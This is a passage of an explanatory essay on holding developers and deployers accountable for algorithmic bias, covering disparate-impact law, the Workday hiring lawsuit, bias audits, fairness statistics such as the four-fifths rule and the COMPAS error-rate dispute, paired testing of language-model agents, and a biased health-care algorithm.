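# Accountability for Algorithmic Bias: Detecting It, Reducing It and Repairing the Harm

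## Algorithmic bias and what accountability for it requires

Algorithmic bias occurs when an automated system systematically treats groups or individuals differently in a way that a stated ethical or legal standard does not justify. Employers, lenders, landlords, hospitals and government agencies use automated systems to help decide whom to hire, lend to, house, treat and investigate. Accountability for algorithmic bias means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain, defend or correct such a difference in treatment, and face consequences for failing to.

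In hiring, for example, an employer advertises a job and several hundred people apply online. Software scores each résumé against the job description and ranks the applicants, and a recruiter reads down the list until there are enough people to interview. The applicant ranked 240th gets a rejection email or no reply. The developer built and sold the software. The employer is the deployer, which uses the software to make decisions about people. An auditor may have examined it for bias. A regulator, in the United States chiefly the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces the law on workplace discrimination. The applicant usually knows less than any of them, and often doesn't know whether software scored the application.

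A lawsuit in California, *Mobley v. Workday*, involves most of these parties. Workday sells personnel software to employers. Derek Mobley, an African American man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and received no offer (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025). More than 15,000 people have since joined the part of the case about age, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of Workday's court filings. The court has not yet decided whether anyone suffered discrimination.

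### Disparity and bias

Suppose the software recommends 30 of every 100 men who apply and 18 of every 100 women. These figures are the groups' selection rates, and the gap between them is a disparity, meaning a measured difference in outcomes or errors between groups, whether or not anything justifies it. Counting can establish a disparity, but establishing bias also requires a judgment about what the employer owes its applicants. If the job is driving a crane and the software passed over everyone without a crane licence, the employer has a plausible defence. The same 12-point gap looks much worse if the job is bookkeeping and the software marked people down for a two-year break in employment.

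One common response is to compare only applicants who are alike in the ways that matter for the job. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguishes a gap that arises because sex is correlated with a legitimate feature, such as education, from a "residual" bias, where the software consistently ranks a woman below a man with identical relevant features. This comparison is more informative than the raw gap, but deciding which features are relevant is still an ethical question. For example, a bank may lend less often to an ethnic minority, but the gap may vanish once an analyst controls for income, assets and credit history. One person might call the bank's software fair because it treats similar borrowers alike, while another calls it biased because earlier discrimination left members of the minority with lower incomes and thinner credit histories,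 and the software passes on that disadvantage. More data will not settle their disagreement, since they can already agree on all the figures.

Bias can also exist without a disparity in outcomes. Ferrara's example is a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so the effects cancel and the selection rates match. Members of the group still face a different decision rule from everyone else.

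Some writers define bias more loosely. *Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026) includes "otherwise disparate performance or outcomes" alongside prejudicial and unjust ones. This lets people raise concerns about a disparity without first showing that it is morally wrong. But it also weakens accountability, because a developer accused of bias solely on the basis of a gap can correctly reply that the gap proves nothing yet. Distinguishing bias from disparity requires the accuser to name a standard, which gives the developer a specific claim to answer.

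### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US employment law has two such standards. Both apply to protected groups, which are defined by a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Disparate treatment is treating someone worse because of the trait, as when an employer's software subtracts points for being female. Disparate impact is a neutral practice that burdens a protected group more and lacks sufficient justification. An employer whose software subtracts points for career breaks may meet this definition, even if nobody involved was thinking about women.

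Disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which Black workers challenged job requirements at a power plant. The U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer may not use a practice that shuts out Black workers and has no demonstrable relation to job performance, whatever the employer intended. The Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) sets out the three steps of proof now used. First, the applicant must show that the practice has a disproportionate effect on a group. The employer may then defend it as "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If that defence succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an available alternative with less effect on that group.

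The two standards can conflict. In *Ricci*, the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because of racial gaps in the scores. The Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case had it used the results. An employer that discards a software ranking because it shows a racial gap could face the same charge.

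Federal enforcement of the disparate-impact standard has largely stopped. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using it, and in June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on it violate the Constitution because they pressure employers to discriminate by race to even out their results. Under the department's reading, an employer only has to show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helpful to a valid business purpose. The applicant would have to prove that the specific practice directly caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective alternative, which is a heavy burden for someone who cannot see the software. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) pointed out that the opinion does not amend the statute or end claims by private individuals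 or under state law. Mobley's private case continues. In July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that lets job applicants bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page.

### The ethical complaints

A rejected applicant may have a grievance that neither legal standard covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, that a person is treated worse than others, from non-comparative ones, that a person is not treated as people should be. Comparing groups can provide evidence only for comparative complaints.

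The most familiar comparative complaint is about being judged by group membership. For example, hiring software trained on data in which people with some trait tend to leave early may mark down an applicant who would have stayed for twenty years. But every prediction from data relies on generalising, and few people object when an employer prefers experienced welders because they usually weld better. The complaint therefore needs a further reason, such as that the trait is unchosen or that employers have long used it to exclude people.

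Another complaint is that software that is accurate on average may still reject far more qualified people in one group than in another. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* cites speech recognition models with clear biases against African Americans. A tool that transcribes recorded interviews and scores the text would turn those transcription errors into lower scores for people who gave good answers.

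Another complaint is that a system deepens a disadvantage people already have. Ferrara describes a credit model that raises a lender's profit while turning away creditworthy minority applicants, because the training data reflect redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Brookings notes a similar problem in hiring, where software trained on past performance reviews may treat those reviews as a measure of skill when they partly reflect bias in the workplace. An employer may use several such tools between advertising a job and making an offer, and small biases in each can add up.

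Being rejected without reasons is a non-comparative complaint, because it would stand even if the software treated every group identically. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that automated systems can reject qualified people for reasons that no one, including the employer, can adequately explain. An arbitrary rule does more harm when many employers use the same algorithm, because it can turn the same people away everywhere instead of from one job. According to one paper in the *Abstracts Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), this is morally problematic even where the system passes the standard fairness tests. It is unclear how far this applies to Workday, which says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, but also that each customer decides whether to switch on the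 matching features and how to configure them.

### Accountability as a relation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a regulator, a parliament or a journalist, can question the actor and judge what it did, and the actor may face consequences. Most later work on algorithms has adopted this definition, which is narrower than the everyday one, since people often use "accountability" as a general term of praise for openness or good conduct.

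Transparency alone does not satisfy the definition, because an organisation can publish information that no particular forum ever examines. Consequences must also be possible. Bovens acknowledges that some scholars would drop this condition and count reporting and debate as sufficient, but in his view the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them, separates being held to account from volunteering information. The body that examines the conduct need not impose the consequences itself. Many national audit offices can expose mismanagement but rely on parliament to compel anyone to fix it, and a bias auditor is in much the same position.

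Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the definition to AI and adds a final stage, in which the developer updates the system, because the purpose is to protect people in future. For a ranking tool, the actor has to be the developer, the deployer or both, since software cannot feel an obligation or pay a fine, though Kun sometimes writes as though the AI itself were the actor. Sources also differ on who belongs in the forum. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) treats the forum as the regulator and adds the public as a third party, with courts often settling disputes over harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that being harmed by someone's blameworthy action is almost always enough to give a person a place in the forum and the power to demand explanations. On that view, a rejected applicant should be able to ask questions directly, which hardly any applicant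 can do today.

The hiring tool shows what happens when a part of the relation is missing.

Accountability for algorithmic bias first requires identifying who must answer for it. Workday told the court in November 2026 that it is a vendor that "made none of the decisions", because recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject. An employer can also deny responsibility, because it cannot see inside the software. If both arguments are accepted, nobody owes the applicant an explanation. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the judge had earlier let the case proceed because Workday's customers had plausibly delegated to it their own job of rejecting and advancing candidates, which would make Workday their agent. *Computer Says No* (2021) summarises the researcher Maranke Wieringa's theoretical argument for a similar view, that several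 actors each owe an account of their own part at each stage of the system's life.

An obligation to explain decisions is of little use if the records do not exist. Workday argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained in the case contain no ages, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. The court will hear these arguments in March 2027. If Workday is right about the data, the missing records may help its defence, but they are also a failure of accountability, since no applicant could have kept them. Schoolteachers in Houston faced the same problem. Their district based dismissals and pay rises on ratings from a proprietary algorithm, and neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software produced them. Kun reports that the teachers won in court about a decade after the algorithm was introduced.

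Without questioning, a developer can issue a favourable statement without having to answer for it. Accountability also requires a forum to judge the answers, and for that it needs a standard. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC has deleted the guidance on discriminatory effects of hiring software that it cited when it backed Mobley. Federal agencies have also retreated from disparate impact, which leaves it mostly to state authorities and people willing to sue to impose consequences.

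### Audits and impact assessments

A bias audit compares a system with stated expectations to find bias, and is meant to help hold someone to account. How much it helps depends on who does the audit and who learns the result.

In an internal audit, the organisation's own staff examine the system. They can see everything and can act before launch, but outsiders may never hear about the audit. Amazon discovered that its résumé tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down. The public learned this from a Reuters reporter a few years later. Until then, no applicant could have asked whether the tool had marked her down.

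In a contracted audit, the company pays an outside firm to do the audit. HireVue, which sells interview and assessment software, hired the consultancy ORCAA. Brookings found that ORCAA read the documentation for one assessment and talked to staff and outside stakeholders, but did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models. HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release and required people to accept a nondisclosure agreement before they could read the audit document.

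An independent auditor does not depend on the company for income or for permission to publish. The closest early example in hiring is the audit of pymetrics, a candidate-screening company, by researchers at Northeastern University. They examined seven models, source code and data to check whether pymetrics correctly applied its own test, the four-fifths rule, and whether demographic data leaked into training. The four-fifths rule is a US rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below 80% of the most selected group's as evidence of adverse impact. Pymetrics paid for the audit, but through a grant delivered before the results, and the researchers kept the right to publish after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems. Kun presents the case as accountability done well, which seems a little generous because the only sanction was publication and the auditors did not disclose bias figures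 for the finished models. An applicant could therefore learn that pymetrics had a sound procedure, but not how a particular employer's model had treated people. Outsiders can also audit without a company's cooperation by sending in pairs of applications that differ only in one detail, such as the name, and comparing the responses.

In an impact assessment, the developer or deployer studies what harm a system might do, usually before using it, and covers risks well beyond bias. An audit checks evidence about a system against a standard. The hiring tool's developer might predict in an assessment that older applicants could fare badly, but only an audit of real rankings would show whether they did. A powerful organisation can use either exercise to look accountable without being so, which Kun, following earlier researchers, calls audit-washing.

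An audit therefore covers only part of the work. For the hiring tool, a framework for accountability has to get someone to carry out seven steps:

1. Measure how the software's outcomes and errors differ between groups.
2. Explain what causes each disparity, and say by what standard it is or is not justified.
3. Verify the figures and the explanation, through someone with no stake in the answer.
4. Report the findings to people who can use them, including applicants.
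5. Correct the software or the way recruiters use it, so that it is less biased from now on. This is mitigation.
6. Repair the harm, by reopening past rejections and compensating the people who lost by them. This is redress, and mitigation does nothing to bring it about: Amazon could scrap its tool without contacting a single woman the tool had marked down.
7. Enforce the other six. A developer or deployer that expects no penalty for skipping a step can skip the first one, and then there is no disparity on record for anyone to explain.

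## Measuring differences between groups

The simplest measures of a difference between groups require only a list of decisions and the group each person belongs to. Others also require data on what happened later, such as whether a defendant reoffended or an applicant did the job well. A developer and its critics can reach opposite conclusions about the same system if they use different measures, even when neither makes an arithmetic mistake.

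### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

If hiring software recommends 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, their selection rates are 50% and 40%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so it is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8 for women and 1 for men. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) uses the same figures to explain New York City's hiring law, which requires some employers to publish these ratios.

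The four-fifths rule sets a threshold impact ratio of 0.8. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The current text from the EEOC (2024) applies the rule to selection rates "less than four-fifths" of the highest group's. The women in the example are at exactly four-fifths, so they are not below the threshold, but they would be if the software had recommended one fewer woman.

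Under the guidelines, a smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnicity but not age or disability, so they don't apply to Mobley's age and disability claims against Workday. Agencies look first at the employer's whole selection process. If interviews close a gap that the software opened, agencies usually won't examine the software by itself, even though closing the gap doesn't help the women whom the software had already rejected.

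Software that ranks people has no selection rate until someone picks a cutoff, and a recruiter who stops reading after 50 names may produce a different impact ratio from one who stops after 200. The ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts selections or rejections. If a tool passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the impact ratio is 0.92, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but the tool rejects women five times as often as men.

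A ratio below 0.8 does not by itself make a practice unlawful, because the employer can still defend it as necessary for the job. The rule's official standing is also weakening. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion against the guidelines from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, left them in effect. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its own hiring regulations. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts in November 2026, effective January 2027. Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination, would not change, but it is unclear whether courts would still treat the guidelines' methods as persuasive.

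### Statistical significance

An impact ratio describes the applicants in the data. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large if the software's underlying selection rate were the same for both groups. The usual test for two selection rates is

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √[ r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

where r₁ and r₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and r is the selection rate for both groups together. With 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, r is 0.45 and z is about 1.4. By convention, analysts call a gap significant when z exceeds 1.96, which happens by chance 5% of the time. Chance would produce a gap as large as this one about 16% of the time, so it is not significant.

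Now suppose the software recommends 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. The impact ratio is still 0.8, but z is about 4.5, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about seven times in a million.

The ratio therefore measures the size of the gap, and the test measures how well the data rule out luck. A small gap can also be statistically significant. If the software recommends 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women, z is 2.8, which is clearly significant, but the ratio is 0.96. An employer could reasonably say that a gap this small matters less, although the software still recommends 200 fewer women than it would at the men's rate.

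A confidence interval gives the range of underlying ratios that fit the data. With 100 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the software might favour men heavily or women slightly. With 1,000 in each group, the interval narrows to between 0.73 and 0.88. That rules out equal selection rates, but the underlying ratio could still be above or below four-fifths.

A non-significant result is weak evidence of fairness. If the software's true selection rates were 50% for men and 40% for women, a test on 100 of each would miss the gap about seven times in ten. An employer with few applicants can therefore pass a significance test even when the gap is real.

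### Small and intersecting groups

The impact ratio can vary widely by chance when groups are small. If software recommended people by tossing a coin, it would favour nobody, but with 10 men and 10 women the lower selection rate would still fall below four-fifths of the higher one 56% of the time. With 100 in each group this would happen about one time in nine, and with 1,000 almost never. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* examines such errors for a range of passing rates and concludes that the rule misses many real cases of discrimination and wrongly flags a substantial share of harmless practices.

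Significance tests guard against these false alarms, but in small groups they rarely detect any difference. If the software recommends 5 of 10 men and 1 of 10 women, the impact ratio is 0.2 and z is still just short of 1.96.

An audit that checks sex and race separately can miss differences between groups defined by both. Suppose an employer has 50 applicants in each of four groups, and the software recommends 40 Black men, 10 white men, 10 Black women and 40 white women. It recommends half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black applicants and half of the white applicants, so separate audits of sex and race find no difference. The audit has to split the applicants by both traits to show that the software recommends 20% of Black women and 80% of white women.

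But splitting applicants by both sex and race also makes the groups smaller. Two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups make ten combinations, so 200 applicants would average 20 per combination. An auditor who runs ten independent tests at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The impact ratio also becomes less reliable, because its denominator is the highest selection rate, which among many small groups is probably high partly by luck.

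Ferrara proposes fitting the test to the size of the group. The method uses a standard test for large groups. For small ones, it uses Bayesian inference, which expresses how plausible each possible disparity is given the data. It also calculates the smallest disparity that could be detected in a group of a given size. Smaller disparities fall in what Ferrara calls a "no-power zone", where the data cannot show unfairness even if it exists. Reporting that zone seems more honest than reporting a pass. For small groups, the EEOC's guidelines suggest looking at a longer period or at similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. Pooling this data gives the auditor more people to count, but it can mix different jobs and software versions.

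### Errors, predictive value and calibration

Selection rates do not reflect who was qualified. To measure errors, an analyst compares each decision with what later happened. By convention, a "positive" is a person who has the property the system looks for, whether or not that property is desirable. For hiring software, this is someone who would do the job well, and for a tool that predicts crime, it is someone who goes on to offend.

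| Measure | What it counts | A complaint it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Of everyone in the group, the share the system labels positive | The system shuts most of us out |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Of the people who turn out negative, the share the system labels positive | I would not have offended, and the system was more likely to call me dangerous |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Of the people who turn out positive, the share the system labels negative | I would have done the job well, and the system was more likely to overlook me |
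| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Of the people the system labels positive, the share who turn out positive | The same label is less reliable for us, or we had to meet a higher standard to get it |
| Calibration | Of the people with a given score, the share who turn out positive, which should be the same in every group | My score overstates my risk compared with the same score in another group |

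Which error matters most depends on how the label is used. A wrong "high risk" label can put a defendant in jail, so the false positive rate matters most in court. In hiring, the false negative rate matters more because a wrong rejection hurts a qualified applicant. Groups can also differ in predictive value, the share of positive labels that prove correct. If 90% of the women whom hiring software recommends turn out to be good workers but only 70% of the men do, the software may have demanded more from women.

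Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain why calibration matters to the person reading the score. If a score of 7 means a 60% risk for one group and a 40% risk for another, a judge has a reason to treat two people with a 7 differently because of their group. Calibration removes that reason by making a 7 mean the same risk in both groups.

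A calibrated score can still have different predictive values for different groups. Suppose a court treats every score above 4 as high risk. If the high-risk members of one group mostly score 9 and those of another mostly score 5, a larger share of the first group's high-risk members will reoffend, even though each score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups.

Equal selection rates are also called statistical parity. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers it suitable for jobs and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime, where it would mean labelling the same share of each group dangerous regardless of what its members do.

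An employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so it cannot directly calculate a false negative rate, the measure a qualified but rejected applicant would most want to see. This is probably one reason hiring audits rely so heavily on selection rates.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about these measures concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters at the news organisation obtained the scores of people whom the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores to criminal records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated scores of 5 and above as higher risk. For the 7,214 defendants with two years of records, the main comparison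 came out like this:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly labelled Black defendants higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Other researchers found that the scores were well calibrated. All of them used the same data, and each side's findings were correct for the measure it used.

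Critics also attacked ProPublica's methods. Some thought the cutoff was too low, but Chouldechova found that the error rates still differed widely between groups at a cutoff of 7. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a more serious mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset, which inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The reoffending rates and predictive values in the table are therefore unreliable. The mistake has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

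ProPublica also ran a regression that controlled for age, sex, prior crimes and later arrests. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. This suggests bias, but the COMPAS questionnaire collects other information, some of which may help predict arrests.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the two sides could not both have had what they wanted. The proof uses only the definitions above. Take a group of N people of whom a share p, the group's base rate, will reoffend.

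The tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people. A share PPV of all its flags are correct, so for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of people it wrongly flags. To get the false positive rate, divide by the N × (1 − p) people who will not reoffend:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups have the same predictive value (0.8) and false negative rate (0.25), but base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 18.8% in the group with the higher base rate and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 4.7% in the other.

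Suppose each group has 1,600 members. In the high-rate group, 800 people will reoffend. The tool flags 600 of them and wrongly flags 150 of the 800 who will not, which gives a predictive value of 0.8. In the low-rate group, 320 people will reoffend. The tool flags 240 of them and wrongly flags 60 of the 1,280 who will not. The predictive value and the share of reoffenders missed are the same in both groups, but someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the high-rate group. Unless the tool predicts perfectly, a developer can equalise that risk only by letting the predictive value or the false negative rate differ between the groups.

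The same formula explains much of the gap between COMPAS's false positive rates for Black and white defendants in Broward County. With ProPublica's counts for Black defendants, it gives their false positive rate of 45%. If the tool had had the same predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants, their lower base rate would have given them a false positive rate of 27%. The difference in base rates alone would therefore have produced a gap of about 17 percentage points before rounding. The actual gap was 21 points, because the tool's predictive value and false negative rate also differed between the groups.

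Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, without any cutoff. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score of people who turn out positive is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of people who turn out negative. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

A few lines of algebra show why. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Call the average score of its positives y and of its negatives x. Then

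p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

If x and y are the same in both groups, this equation has to hold for two different values of p. That is possible only if x is 0 and y is 1, so the tool must give every negative a score of 0 and every positive a score of 1.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that meeting the fairness conditions even approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Their result applies to any way of assigning scores, including a judge's own estimates, so replacing the software with people would not remove the conflict.

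### What the theorems leave open

The conflict can be small when groups have similar base rates. If the base rates in the earlier example were 0.5 and 0.45 instead of 0.5 and 0.2, the false positive rates would be 18.8% and 15.3%. For many jobs, the share of applicants who could do the work may be similar enough across groups that an employer can come close to satisfying every measure. A developer could not then dismiss a large gap in error rates by citing the theorems, because the gap would need some other explanation.

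Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a calibrated system can also equalise one kind of error between groups, such as the false negative rate, but that doing so works no better than replacing some of the system's predictions with random ones. A court or employer could instead keep the calibrated scores and use a different cutoff for each group, but treating people with the same score differently because of their race or sex looks very much like disparate treatment.

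A more basic reply is that unequal error rates may not be unfair. A false positive rate is an average over people in very different situations. If more members of one group are young and have several past arrests, more of those who won't reoffend will resemble people who do. A tool that treats everyone with the same record identically will then wrongly flag more of them, even though no one got a worse score because of race. The objection is that the group still bears more of the wrongful detention, and its members may have longer arrest records because the police watched them more closely. ProPublica quotes researchers who raised the possibility that bias in the justice system distorts the measurement of "true" recidivism. A tool perfectly calibrated to arrests would reproduce any such distortion.

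I find neither side's measure decisive without knowing what a flag does to people.

Chouldechova calculates the effect of a simple policy in which a high-risk label brings a longer penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups equals the extra length multiplied by the gap in their false positive rates. If a high score in Broward County had meant 30 more days in jail, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would have served about six more days, on average, than white defendants. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. In that case, people wrongly labelled low risk have a stronger complaint than people wrongly labelled high risk, who get help they didn't need.

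### Who should choose the measure

Kleinberg and colleagues decline to say which measure should take priority, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Someone still has to choose a measure, but a developer is badly placed to do so alone, because it can calculate every measure in private and announce the one on which its product does best. Gerchick and colleagues describe a similar danger, "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select the data or models that give the most flattering results.

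A legislature or regulator can reduce the danger by naming the measure in advance, as the federal agencies did for selection rates. That makes the choice public, so voters and courts can challenge it. But a single measure will suit some uses badly, so the body that chooses it should hear from the people subject to the decisions and explain which complaint it has put first.

Publishing the underlying counts for each group lets others check the choice of measure, whoever made it. ProPublica printed how many Black and white defendants fell into each combination of label and outcome, and it released its data. Chouldechova could therefore test the developer's preferred measure as well as ProPublica's, neither of which she could have tested from a single published ratio.

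### Paired tests

Group comparisons involve people who differ in experience, education and much else. Paired tests avoid this problem because the two applications in each pair differ in only one detail. If the results differ consistently, that detail is the likely reason.

Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 résumés through screening software, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The software recommends 400 under both names, 65 only under the man's and 35 only under the woman's, and rejects the other 500 under both. The selection rates are 46.5% and 43.5%, so the impact ratio is 0.94, and the ordinary significance test gives a z of only 1.3. But only the 100 résumés with different results are evidence of which name the software favours. If the name made no difference, they should split about evenly, and a split of 65 to 35 gives z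 = (65 − 35)/√100 = 3. The software treats the names differently, even though it easily passes the four-fifths rule.

Language models are convenient to test this way because an auditor can run thousands of pairs. But their answers to the same input can change from one run to the next, so the auditor also needs to submit some identical copies to measure how often this happens.

Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, applied a looser version of the method to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks for people. A model wrote 20 personas for each group, with groups defined by race, gender identity or political ideology. GPT-5.4 played each persona and chose between two reasonable actions in the same everyday scenario, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The researchers measured the gap in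 rates between the groups that chose an action most and least often.

They tested 804 combinations of an activity and a trait, and found 506 cases with a statistically significant gap. Some patterns recurred across unrelated scenarios. In 20 cases that offered both a formal channel, such as an online portal, and an informal one, such as a text message, Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose the formal channel 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian personas.

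The 506 cases do not show how common such bias is, because the researchers searched for it. They discarded scenarios with small early gaps, let the model rewrite failed ones up to three times, and did not adjust the significance tests for the repeated attempts. Even so, chance would produce only about 40 significant results in 804 single attempts, and perhaps 150 if every combination had four attempts, so most of the cases are probably real. Their cause is less clear, because the personas had different backgrounds, personalities and preferences as well as different traits, and a stereotype could have entered when the model wrote a persona or when it made the choice. Swapping only the names would avoid this ambiguity.

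The researchers also asked 500 US adults which of 306 cases most deserved review. Participants cared more about high stakes and broad relevance than about the size of the disparity. Some accepted a disparity because it matched what they already believed. For example, when female personas set off a siren on seeing a stranger more often than male ones did, one participant objected to the stereotype and another called it realistic. Such responses are a reason to be cautious about letting public opinion alone decide which disparities matter.

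Paired tests are much better at finding disparate treatment than disparate impact. Software that penalizes career breaks will score the same résumé equally under a man's or a woman's name. It will therefore pass the test, but it may still recommend far fewer women because more women than men have taken such breaks. Removing names from applications would also allow the software to pass, but would leave the penalty in place.

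Changing only one detail is also difficult. A name can suggest class, religion or age as well as race, and making an applicant 20 years older means changing the work history too. Invented applicants cannot show whether the software picks good workers, because they never do the job.

Ferrara offers a way to test for "residual" bias in rankings of real applicants when the auditor cannot see inside the software. The method statistically removes from both the ranking and the protected trait whatever the job-related features explain, then tests whether what remains of the two is still associated. The auditor needs every applicant's features, rank and protected trait. If the auditor counts career breaks as job-related, the method will treat the penalty for them as legitimate.

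## Tracing a disparity to its cause

Suppose an audit finds that hiring software recommends 50% of men and 40% of women. The developer may have trained the software on reviews by managers who underrated women. The training data may have included too few women. The software may subtract points for career breaks, or the employer may have set the cut-off score just above where many women fall. Any of these could produce an impact ratio of 0.8, but each needs a different remedy. If biased reviews are the cause, collecting more reviews from the same managers would only add more biased data.

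An average can also hide a disparity. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The two patterns cancel out across all jobs, so an auditor should split the results by job before looking for causes.

A gap in error rates, as in the COMPAS dispute, may only reflect a different mix of people in each group. Suppose hiring software classifies 95% of clear-cut applicants correctly and 70% of borderline ones, whatever their race. If 80% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants are clear-cut, its overall accuracy will be 90% for white applicants and 80% for Black applicants. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) suggests weighting the results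 so that both groups have the same mix of cases. This would eliminate the gap in the hiring example, which suggests that the software treats similar applicants alike. The auditor would still need to ask why so many Black applicants look borderline on the information the software uses.

Statistics alone can't show what caused a disparity. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus illustrate this with a dataset of visa applicants' countries, religions, jobs and results in a 2020 *Nature* article, reprinted in Responsible Data Science's university course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. The data can look identical whether or not religion affects the decision. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor needs experiments, knowledge of the institution, or assumptions that others can check.

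### The choice of what to predict

Developers train software to predict a recorded outcome, called the target or label. The target is often a proxy, because the institution has no record of what it cares about.

The best-known example comes from US health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in *Science* in October 2019, examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

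Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, target and scores of one such algorithm, as well as the patients' later outcomes. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They checked each patient's score, which was based on one year's insurance claims, against the patient's illness and medical costs in the following year.

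Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with equal scores. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

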